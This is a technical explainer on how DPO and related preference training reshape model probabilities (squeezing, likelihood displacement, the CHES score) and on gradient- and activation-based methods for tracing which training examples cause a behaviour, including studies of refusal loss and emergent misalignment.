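|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.01 token | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| The 0.20 token | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| The 0.70 token | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

When we push down the token with probability 0.01, the most likely token gains 0.103. The target started at only 0.01 and loses 0.008, so the remaining 0.095 comes from the other two tokens, although the update didn't target them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

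The push also doesn't weaken as the target's probability falls. The first step increases the size of the target's residual from 0.99 to 0.998, and a second push raises the favourite's probability to 0.891. In DPO, only the shrinking coefficient weakens the push.

### What is proved and what is only a tendency

Two of these results hold for any starting distribution and step size: the target becomes less likely, and the most likely of the other tokens becomes more likely. The softmax multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\Delta z_v}$ and divides by the probability-weighted average of these factors. The target has the smallest factor, which is below the average, so its probability falls, and the most likely other token has the largest, which is above the average, so its probability rises.

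Ren and Sutherland prove both results for logistic regression, where the features stay fixed and only the output layer learns. They describe three further patterns as trends, with no guarantee:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- A peakier starting distribution squeezes more.
- An unlikely target makes the squeezing worse, in that the bystanders lose more and the favourite gains more.

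For a small step, we can work out exactly which bystanders gain. The log-probability of any token $i$ other than the target changes by

$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\epsilon\Big(p_i+p_y-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

In the example, the squared probabilities sum to about 0.538. When the 0.01 token is pushed down, another token gains only if its probability is above 0.528. When the 0.20 token is pushed down, the threshold is 0.338. In both cases, only the most likely token gains. When the most likely token is pushed down, every other token gains.

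The four-token case shows the first trend. When we push against the 0.01 token, the 0.20 token loses 30% of its probability and the 0.09 token loses 38%. The case can't show the second trend because it has only one starting distribution. If all four tokens start at 0.25 instead, a unit push against one of them raises each of the others to about 0.297, so none of them is squeezed. The formula explains the difference, since a peaky distribution has a larger sum of squares, which raises the probability a token needs in order to gain.

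The toy case supports only half of the third trend. The 0.09 token loses slightly more when the target is the 0.01 token than when it is the 0.20 token, ending at 0.056 instead of 0.061. But the favourite gains less, reaching 0.803 instead of 0.877. With the same distribution and step size, pushing down a likelier token always leaves more probability for each of the others. An unlikely target makes squeezing worse in a different sense, because most of the favourite's gain comes from bystanders. Their share of that gain is 92% when the target is the 0.01 token and 18% when it is the 0.20 token.

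Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing down one class spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution with most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely one, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$ raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, which they think may be due to a larger effective step.

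The two guarantees don't necessarily hold in a full network, where tokens share parameters. In the two-parameter model from the first section, all three answers start with a probability of one third. Pushing B down lowers A and raises C, because B's gradient has an inner product of 2 with A's and −7 with C's. By the softmax argument, A and C would have gained equally.

They also don't apply when the upward and downward pushes in a pair act in the same context, because the predicted distribution then cancels. Suppose a DPO step prefers the 0.20 token to the 0.01 token and changes their logits by +1 and −1. The most likely token drops from 0.70 to 0.523, and the preferred token rises from 0.20 to 0.407. So DPO doesn't squeeze probability towards the most likely token at the first position where two responses differ.

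Squeezing can begin only after that point, where the two contexts differ and nothing cancels the push exactly. Ren and Sutherland make the same distinction and leave the interaction of the two forces to later work. The logits that rise are those of tokens that were already likely in the dispreferred text. The push changes predictions elsewhere only through the neural tangent kernel, so it boosts the top token in another context mainly when that context is similar and has the same top token.

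### Nearly every probed response becomes less likely

Ren and Sutherland repeated their probing experiment with off-policy DPO, using the same datasets and response types as for SFT. The probabilities of nearly all the probed responses fell, in some cases after a brief rise. The preferred response, the random sentences and the shuffled text all became less likely.

Both forces are visible in how quickly each kind of response lost probability. The preferred response lost it more slowly than its rephrasings, which training did not directly push up. The dispreferred response lost it faster than its rephrasings. Rephrasings of the preferred response also lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the dispreferred one, even though the model trained on neither set.

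These differences don't explain why everything fell. Pushing down the dispreferred response should also lower similar responses, but Ren and Sutherland argue that this effect would be too weak on most of the probes to make them fall so fast. They ask where the probability went, though in absolute terms the probes had almost none to lose, since a response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about $10^{-56}$. The question makes more sense for single tokens, where a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 means that other tokens gain 0.1 in total.

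They fed the model the preferred response one token at a time, recorded the log-probability of whichever token had the highest probability at each position, and added these up. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total rose by 50, from −113 to −63, which is more than the 40 that the preferred response's log-probability gained during SFT. For a 100-token response, the geometric mean of the top token's probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

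This sum measures how concentrated the predictions are. It can be compared directly with the log-probability of the preferred response, but it isn't the log-probability of a text the model would write, because the context at every position comes from the preferred response and the top token can change during training. The two sums have the same term wherever the preferred response's token is also the model's top token. The gap between the sums grew by more than 50, and all of that growth must come from positions where the two tokens differ. At those positions, the top token became more probable relative to the preferred response's token.

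This is good evidence that DPO made the predictions more concentrated while most probed responses became less likely, as squeezing predicts. It is weaker evidence that the push against the dispreferred response was the cause, because DPO was also pushing the preferred response up throughout. That upward push can also raise the sum at positions where the preferred token is already the most likely one. Razin and colleagues offer a different explanation for why preferred responses become less likely, based on the geometry of the model's embeddings.

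Ren and Sutherland also varied the length of SFT before DPO, using zero, one or ten epochs and the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the SFT stage, the faster the probed responses lost probability once DPO began. They attribute this to longer SFT making the starting distribution peakier and the dispreferred responses less likely, both of which should make squeezing worse. The comparison can't separate these effects because longer SFT changes both at once.

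### The proposed link to repetitive text

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases. If a phrase has just appeared several times, the model may already assign the highest probability to repeating it again. Squeezing then raises that probability further, which makes sampling less likely to break the repetition. They add that the problem could get worse in methods that train a model repeatedly on its own answers, because each round would further raise the probability of outputs the model already favoured after the previous round.

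The evidence linking concentrated predictions to repetitive answers is thin. The paper cites work by Holtzman and colleagues on repetitive text, but that work dates from 2020, three years before DPO, so DPO can't be the original cause. The paper's own evidence is two examples of degenerate answers, one from a model trained in the usual way and one from a model whose SFT stage also included the dispreferred responses. It reports that such answers were less common in the second model but doesn't give a rate. A better test would count repeated phrases in sampled answers throughout DPO and check whether the rate rises as the predictions become more concentrated.

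Squeezing raises the probability of whichever token is already most likely, so whether it does harm depends on the starting model. After SFT on correct answers, that token will often be correct, and concentrating probability on it could improve the answers.

### Unlikely responses and easy negatives

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* attributes the squeezing effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent". On this view, the damage depends on which responses training pushes down, and pushing responses down is not a mistake in itself.

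Pushing down an on-policy response is mostly like pushing down the 0.70 token, whose probability spread over all the other tokens. Off-policy responses may contain very unlikely tokens, and pushing those down takes probability from some other tokens instead. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason on-policy methods often perform better than off-policy DPO, though they suspect there are others.

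The updates from pushing down on-policy responses also tend to cancel. If training pushed down each token exactly as often as the model produced it, the average change in the logits would be zero. The same is true of whole responses, because score vectors average to zero over samples from the model. At the first step, pushing down an unselected set of the model's own answers therefore has no net effect on average. Any net effect comes from selection, such as keeping only the wrong answers.

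Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, make a similar argument about vision-language models, which answer questions about images or caption them. They argue that much of the training effort is wasted on pushing down "easy negatives", which are dispreferred responses that are obviously wrong and already very unlikely. They use "squeezing effect" more loosely than Ren and Sutherland, to include the mismatch between an easy negative's small loss and its large gradient.

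DPO's shrinking coefficient gives some protection against this, but Zhang and colleagues consider that protection too weak when $\sigma(\beta\tilde m)$ is between about 0.8 and 0.99. With $\beta=0.1$, those values correspond to adjusted margins from about 14 to 46. The coefficient starts training at 0.05 and drops from 0.02 to 0.001 across this range, so the push remains substantial only at the lower end.

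Easy negatives are a larger problem at the start of training, when every pair has the same loss. DPO then pushes down a nonsensical caption with the same coefficient as a plausible one, no matter how unlikely the nonsensical caption already was.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the dispreferred term by a weight that approaches zero when the response's average log-probability per token is low. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows caption quality on COCO, measured by overlap with human captions (BLEU-4), and accuracy on MMBench, a set of questions about images.

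| Training | COCO captions (BLEU-4) | MMBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 84.9 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 84.9 |
| Weighted DPO | 39.6 | 89.6 |

Ordinary DPO scored below SFT on both measures, though it did slightly better than SFT on some other captioning scores. Zhang and colleagues credit most of their method's gain to the weight, based on ablations. Their full method also changes the SFT stage and draws most of its dispreferred responses from the model, so the comparison in the table doesn't isolate the weight's effect. The weight also raises the ratio $d_w/d_l$, which makes it easier for the preferred response to rise whether or not squeezing occurs. The results are consistent with harm from easy negatives, but benchmark scores don't measure where the probability went.

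### One pair and many pairs

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of a single training step, first on one preference pair and then on a whole batch. With one pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. One other response, similar in meaning to the preferred one, also became more likely, while most others hardly changed. With a whole batch, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

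They attribute the difference to similarities in meaning, which let the update for one response affect others. This is stronger evidence for interactions between examples than for squeezing within one example. It doesn't rule out squeezing, since one small step may change most responses too little to measure, while Ren and Sutherland's curves cover several epochs.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a response becomes more likely whenever it wins more comparisons in the data than the model predicts, and that responses outside the data don't change. Their formula includes only the effect of a response's own gradient, not the inner products between different responses or the requirement that probabilities sum to one, so it can't predict squeezing.

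In their larger experiments, they replaced only the preferred responses. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they sampled several answers per prompt and used the one that a reward model scored highest. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and 58.6% after a second round. Better preferred responses seem to help, but these experiments don't test whether the source of the dispreferred ones matters.

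### Dispreferred responses from smaller models

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the dispreferred responses, and their results partly contradict the squeezing account. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first with SFT on correct programs by GPT-4o, then with DPO on 24,248 new prompts. Each DPO pair had a correct GPT-4o program as the preferred response and an incorrect program as the dispreferred one. For each Qwen model, they changed only which model had written the incorrect programs.

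The table has the results for the 14-billion-parameter model on 5,000 new problems. The log-probability is the average per token under the reference model. "Greedy" means always choosing the most likely token, and the last two columns come from four sampled programs per problem.

| Source of dispreferred programs | Log-probability per token | Greedy (%) | Average of four (%) | At least one of four (%) |
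|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, after SFT | −0.087 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 73.7 |
| The same model before SFT | −0.226 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 72.3 |
| 7B model | −0.221 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 73.1 |
| 3B model | −0.292 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| 1.5B model | −0.268 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| 0.5B model | −0.385 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 73.5 |
| None (more SFT instead) | – | 62.5 | 60.9 | 72.7 |

Using the model's own programs as dispreferred responses gave the lowest average accuracy, and DPO on them left the model below the 60.2% it had reached after SFT. They should have been the best choice if unlikely dispreferred responses do more harm. Across all four model sizes, programs from any smaller model led to higher average accuracy than the model's own, whether it wrote them before or after SFT. The advantage of using a smaller model's responses was weaker and less consistent in mathematics. On MATH-500, the 72-billion-parameter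 model scored 91.8% with its own answers and 91.5% with those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

These sources differ in more than likelihood. The 7B model's programs were about as likely as those the 14B model wrote before SFT, but led to average accuracy two points higher. To isolate the effect of likelihood, Cai and colleagues sampled eight programs per prompt from each source and chose either a less likely or a more likely one. They kept a prompt only if the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had nearly the same length. The less likely programs gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points, though some of these gaps are small.

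This contradicts Ren and Sutherland only to a limited extent. Even the 0.5B model's programs had a geometric mean probability of 0.68 per token, compared with 0.92 for programs from the model being trained, so neither set was unlikely in the way a token at $10^{-5}$ is. But a set with a high average can still contain a few very unlikely tokens, and those receive the strongest push.

Squeezing could also explain a pattern in the accuracy figures. After DPO on its own programs, the 14B model did 5.1 points worse when sampling than when choosing greedily. With the 3B model's programs, the gap was 1.7 points, although both versions solved about 74% of problems at least once in four attempts. In all four model sizes, the gap was widest after training on the model's own post-SFT programs. Pushing down likely answers spreads probability out, as in the toy case, so sampling would pick the best answer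 less often. Training on less likely programs may have helped partly by keeping probability on the most likely answer, which was usually right. This is a conjecture, because accuracy doesn't directly measure how concentrated the predictions are.

The most extreme test replaced the dispreferred programs with gibberish of the same length. The 14B model reached 60.9%, the same as with more SFT, although squeezing would suggest that such unlikely text does the most damage. Training suppressed the gibberish more than it suppressed any real program, so the margin probably grew quickly and ended the push. The push may also have hardly affected the model's programs, because gibberish is so unlike code. Real incorrect programs paired with the wrong prompts gave 62.0%, and shuffling the tokens of those programs gave 61.7%. A useful dispreferred response therefore seems to need some content from the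 task as well as a fairly low probability.

Cai and colleagues also directly measured the log-probability of the preferred responses, on 512 fixed prompts for the 14B model. The average fell with all six sources, by between 6.7 and 10.9. It fell least with the 0.5B model's programs (6.7), which were the least likely, and the 14B model's own programs (6.8), which were the most likely.

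## Finding the training examples responsible

A developer can't tell from a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses which pairs caused it. Computing both score vectors for every pair is slow, so Razin and colleagues derived a faster score that needs only the model's hidden embeddings, which come from a single forward pass over the data.

### Unembeddings and one-token responses

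In a real network, many layers of shared weights compute a prompt's hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues simplify this by treating the hidden embedding of every possible text as its own set of trainable parameters. The only other parameters are the token unembeddings, which are the rows of the output matrix, one per token. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product of its unembedding $u_v$ and the hidden embedding $h$.

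When both responses are single tokens, they follow the same prompt and share one hidden embedding. A DPO step moves that embedding along $u_w-u_l$, the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. Among the other tokens, those whose unembeddings point furthest in this direction gain the most log-probability. The preferred token does worse the larger this sum is:

$$\langle u_w,u_l\rangle+\sum_{v\ne y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(v\mid x)\,\langle u_v,\,u_w-u_l\rangle$$

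The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second term is large when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point along $u_w-u_l$, because those tokens then take probability from the preferred token.

In the two-parameter model from the first section, for example, the parameters act as a hidden embedding, and the unembeddings of A, B and C are $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$. Suppose A is "No", B is "Never" and C is "Yes". The DPO step from that section then trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". It moves the hidden embedding along $(-1,-1)$, which raises the logit of "Yes" and shifts probability to it from both "No" and "Never".

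Unembeddings often encode meaning as directions. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one unembedding from the other removes most of that shared meaning, and the remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement. This explains how probability can move to a token with the opposite meaning.

### Preferring No to Never

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that contain a statement, which the model agrees or disagrees with in one token. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

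| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
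| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and forms of "sure" |

The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. The largest drop, in Llama-3-8B, moved probability from "Yes" to the same word in lower case or with a leading space, which are separate tokens. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In these runs, it was catastrophic when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings.

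The results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO, so neither prior SFT nor the specific form of the DPO loss is necessary for them.

### The CHES score

Longer responses add a second source of displacement. After two responses diverge, every position has a different context and so, in the simplified network, its own hidden embedding. The responses then share only the output matrix. For that matrix, the inner product of two token gradients is the inner product of their residuals times the inner product of their hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues sum these products over pairs of tokens, one from each response, and subtract the same sum over pairs within the preferred response. They prove that the larger this difference is, the worse the preferred response does.

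The residual factors always lie between −2 and 2, and they were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. Setting them all to one leaves only the hidden embeddings. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the dispreferred response, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

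$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$, which is positive exactly when gradient entanglement makes DPO lower the probability of the preferred response. CHES roughly estimates that quantity from the output layer alone, without accounting for which tokens the responses contain or how likely they are.

Suppose the embeddings of the preferred response sum to $(2,1)$, which has a squared length of 5. If those of the dispreferred response sum to $(3,1)$, the inner product is 7 and the score is $7 - 5 = 2$, which predicts a fall. If they sum to $(1,-1)$ instead, the inner product is 1 and the score is $1 - 5 = -4$.

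The score depends on which response is preferred, even though its name contains "similarity". Swapping the roles of $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$ changes it from 2 to $7-10=-3$. Two identical responses score zero, and a pair can score higher than that if the dispreferred sum points the same way as the preferred sum and is longer. The exact DPO condition has the same asymmetry, since a preferred response's probability can fall only if the dispreferred response has the longer score vector.

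### Training on high-scoring and low-scoring pairs

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked every pair in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs each from the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top of the ranking. They then ran DPO on each subset separately and measured how the average log-probability of its preferred responses changed.

On UltraFeedback, the order was exactly as predicted in every model. The higher a subset's scores, the further its preferred responses fell, and in the low-scoring subsets they rose. The results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

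Two other measures, edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, failed to identify the responsible examples. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and Pal and colleagues had linked it to the fall in the preferred response's likelihood. In almost all subsets chosen by either measure, preferred responses became more likely. The failure of edit distance is not very surprising, because two nearly identical responses have nearly identical embedding sums and so a CHES score near zero, which may not be high for the dataset.

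In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response is often longer than the preferred one, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly all point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between them were positive. If every inner product had the same value $c$, the score would be $c\,|y_w|(|y_l|-|y_w|)$. A pair with a 100-token preferred response would then score $5000c$ if the dispreferred response had 150 tokens and $-5000c$ if it had 50, whatever the responses contained.

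Length affects displacement, because more tokens usually mean a longer score vector. But neither edit distance nor the last embeddings capture the difference in length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the score's success comes from length alone. Ranking by length difference would have been a useful additional baseline.

Length causes more trouble when a developer uses the score to filter data. Keeping only low-scoring pairs would keep those with longer preferred responses, and training on them could teach the model to write at greater length. For filtering, Razin and colleagues therefore replace each sum with an average over tokens:

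$$\overline{\text{CHES}}=\Big\langle\frac{H_w}{|y_w|},\frac{H_l}{|y_l|}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\frac{H_w}{|y_w|}\Big\|^2$$

If $(2,1)$ is the sum over two tokens and $(3,1)$ the sum over three, the averages are $(1,0.5)$ and about $(1,0.33)$. The score is now about −0.08, compared with 2 before normalisation. Most of the original score came from the third token.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

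Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from each model. They used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and preferred refusals to other answers. When both answers had the same label, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

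After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Refusal was the training's only goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training the model to prefer "No" to "Never". It raises the probability of one refusal and lowers that of a very similar one, and some of the probability goes to answers that comply. These pairs were also on-policy, so displacement is not limited to dispreferred responses that the model would rarely write.

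Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. It also raised the rate by more than training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but above that, displacement lowered the refusal rate again. The smaller dataset may partly explain why the rate no longer dropped, which training on a random 5% of the pairs would have tested, but it is less likely to explain why the rate rose.

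Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. The refusal rate dropped when Razin and colleagues trained on only the two-refusal pairs, and also when they trained on only the two-non-refusal pairs. In this dataset, a developer could have used the judge's labels to discard such pairs without computing embeddings. The score is more useful when nobody has labels for the difference that matters. Razin and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering by the score improves general instruction following, where displacement may often be harmless.

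### Tracing a behaviour with gradients

CHES concerns a pair's effect on its own preferred response. But a developer may notice that a finetuned model behaves in a new way and want to know which of several hundred thousand training examples caused this. Finding them requires taking the inner product of each example with an example of the behaviour.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn. They define the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ as the total drop in the loss on $z'$ over all the steps that used $z$. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the drop in the test loss from the start of training to the end. To first order, the influence is

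$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z;\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z';\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

For SFT, each term is the learning rate times the inner product of two score vectors. The SFT step on A in the two-parameter model therefore had an influence of +0.2 on B and −0.3 on C. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents.

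The first-order approximation is fairly accurate. In a small digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. But real training uses batches of many examples and optimizers other than plain gradient descent, which is why *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the ideal version as unrealistic. The practical version divides each example's inner product by the batch size. It also replaces the sum over steps with a sum over a few saved checkpoints, which may make the estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Garima and colleagues got better results from checkpoints taken while the loss was falling quickly than from the same number spread evenly over training.

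The method was tested on an image classifier trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. The images were ranked by their influence on themselves, which grows with the squared length of their gradients. Mislabelled images tend to have larger gradients, so they should rank near the top. More than 80% of them were in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two other methods.

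TracIn measures an example's effect during one training run, which can differ from the effect of removing it. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, both can have high influence under TracIn, but removing one may change nothing because the model still trains on the other. Influence functions, an older family of methods, estimate the effect of removal. They multiply one gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Approximating this inverse takes a lot of computation for a large model.

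In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapt TracIn to choose SFT data for a target task. They first train a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, they compute the gradient of each candidate example, rescale it as the Adam optimizer would, and randomly project it down to 8,192 numbers. They do the same, without the rescaling, for a handful of examples of the target task. A candidate's score is the sum over checkpoints of the learning rate times the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of the target examples. They keep the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

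They use the cosine because their loss is an average over tokens, which gives long answers shorter gradients. With plain inner products, short answers dominated the selection and the results got much worse. But the cosine ignores gradient length, so two examples get the same score if their gradients have the same direction, even if one gradient is a hundred times longer.

### Gradient similarity for preference pairs

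*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applies LESS after DPO by turning each example of the behaviour into a pair, with the unwanted response as preferred and an acceptable response as dispreferred. It then uses the gradients of the DPO loss.

Written with score vectors, the comparison has four parts. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ belong to the training pair and $s_w'$ and $s_l'$ to the behaviour pair, the inner product of the two gradients is proportional to

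$$\langle s_w,s_w'\rangle-\langle s_w,s_l'\rangle-\langle s_l,s_w'\rangle+\langle s_l,s_l'\rangle$$

Suppose the behaviour is complying with harmful requests. A training pair can encourage it because the preferred response resembles compliance (the first term) or because the dispreferred response resembles a refusal (the last term). Computing the four terms separately would show which term is responsible, whereas the combined score doesn't.

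With plain gradients, the cosine also removes the DPO coefficient. If two pairs have the same gradient direction, they get the same score, even if the model already separates one by a wide margin and has not yet learned the other. The first pair hardly contributes to training. The inner product would keep this difference.

### Comparing gradients with activations in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. After DPO on 378,341 pairs, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", though it refused the same requests without the instruction. The SFT checkpoint refused both versions. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with a compliant answer preferred over a refusal.

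Their own method uses activations, the numbers that a layer produces for each token. For every training pair, they run the SFT model on both responses, average the activations over the tokens of each, and subtract the dispreferred average from the preferred one. They compute the same difference between harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, and average those differences into a single probing vector. They score each training pair by the cosine between its difference and the probing vector.

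The probing method is closely related to CHES, which we can rewrite as $-\langle H_w,\,H_w-H_l\rangle$. Both scores compare the difference between the two responses with another vector, which represents the pair's own preferred response in CHES and a behaviour in the probing method. Both need only forward passes.

To compare the methods, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, repeated the whole DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint, and measured how often the model complied on 120 test prompts. With no pairs removed, it complied 7.63% of the time.

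| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | – |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |
| Probing vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |
| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |

Gradient similarity did better than the probing vector when few examples were removed, but much worse when 30,000 were removed. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients capture local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples less like the behaviour, while activations capture meaning. They didn't test this explanation.

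Some of the differences may also be noise. The confidence intervals, mostly ±0.2 to ±0.5 points, come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. The three random removals differ by up to 1.5 points, so 3.10% and 3.30% are indistinguishable, though the gap at 30,000 is probably real.

Swapping the two responses in the top-ranked pairs, so that training prefers the refusal, gave less consistent results. With 30,000 swaps, the rate fell to 1.66% for the probing vector and 2.51% for LESS. With 12,000, it was 2.57% for LESS but 6.33% for the probing vector, worse than the 5.16% from swapping random pairs. Swapping 30,000 pairs also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5% to between 68% and 70%, even when the pairs were random. Removing pairs did not clearly harm mathematics or instruction following.

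All of these results come from one model family and one behaviour. The compute savings are more general, because the probing method needs no backward passes.

### Attribution to a concept

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to estimate how much each training example changes the strength of a concept inside the model, such as "evil", which it represents as a direction $v$ in the activations. Ordinary influence functions estimate the effect on the loss on a test answer, but a test example contains many details besides the behaviour of interest. In one of the paper's cases, a model's answer about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, and ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

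They derive two scores that take less compute by replacing first the Hessian and then the kernel between the two inputs with the identity matrix. The second replacement is drastic, since the kernel links one input to another. Together, the replacements leave the inner product of $v$ with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Projection difference approximates that gradient by the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector filter uses only the activations for the training text.

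| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the slower two methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They built four SFT datasets, each half harmless and half bad: harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong mathematics. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and had a language model rate how evil the retrained model's answers were. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute did nearly as well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with opinions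 and medical advice. On the mathematics data, where nothing in the text looks evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

The methods ranked differently on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people. SFT on all of it raised Qwen2-7B's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest also raised the score to 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, though the ratings are so low that the differences in safety are small. All the experiments used SFT, so they don't show how the methods compare on preference pairs.

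### Does gradient similarity follow form or content?

Xia and colleagues reported that LESS finds training examples that use the reasoning a task requires, not just ones that share surface features such as language and topic. Kim, Jung and colleagues challenged this interpretation in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026), pointing out that a given kind of task usually comes with a particular answer format. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, are often multiple choice, so a method that matched only the format would seem to have matched the knowledge.

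To separate the two, they took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, mathematics, science and code, and rewrote the answers in seven formats. Two were binary (such as true or false), four were multiple choice (such as A to D), and one was JSON, a structured text format. This gave 35 datasets, and they took 64 examples from each. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone, and left out the embedding and output matrices so that shared answer tokens could not directly raise the similarity.

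Individual gradients are noisy, which lowers the average cosine between any two datasets. Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing that average by $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are both 0.1, a raw cosine of 0.04 becomes 0.4.

Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different classes of format had a cosine of about zero, no higher than datasets that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of finetuning.

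They then examined the data that LESS selected for three benchmarks. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the full pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, which requires it, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, whose answers are short.

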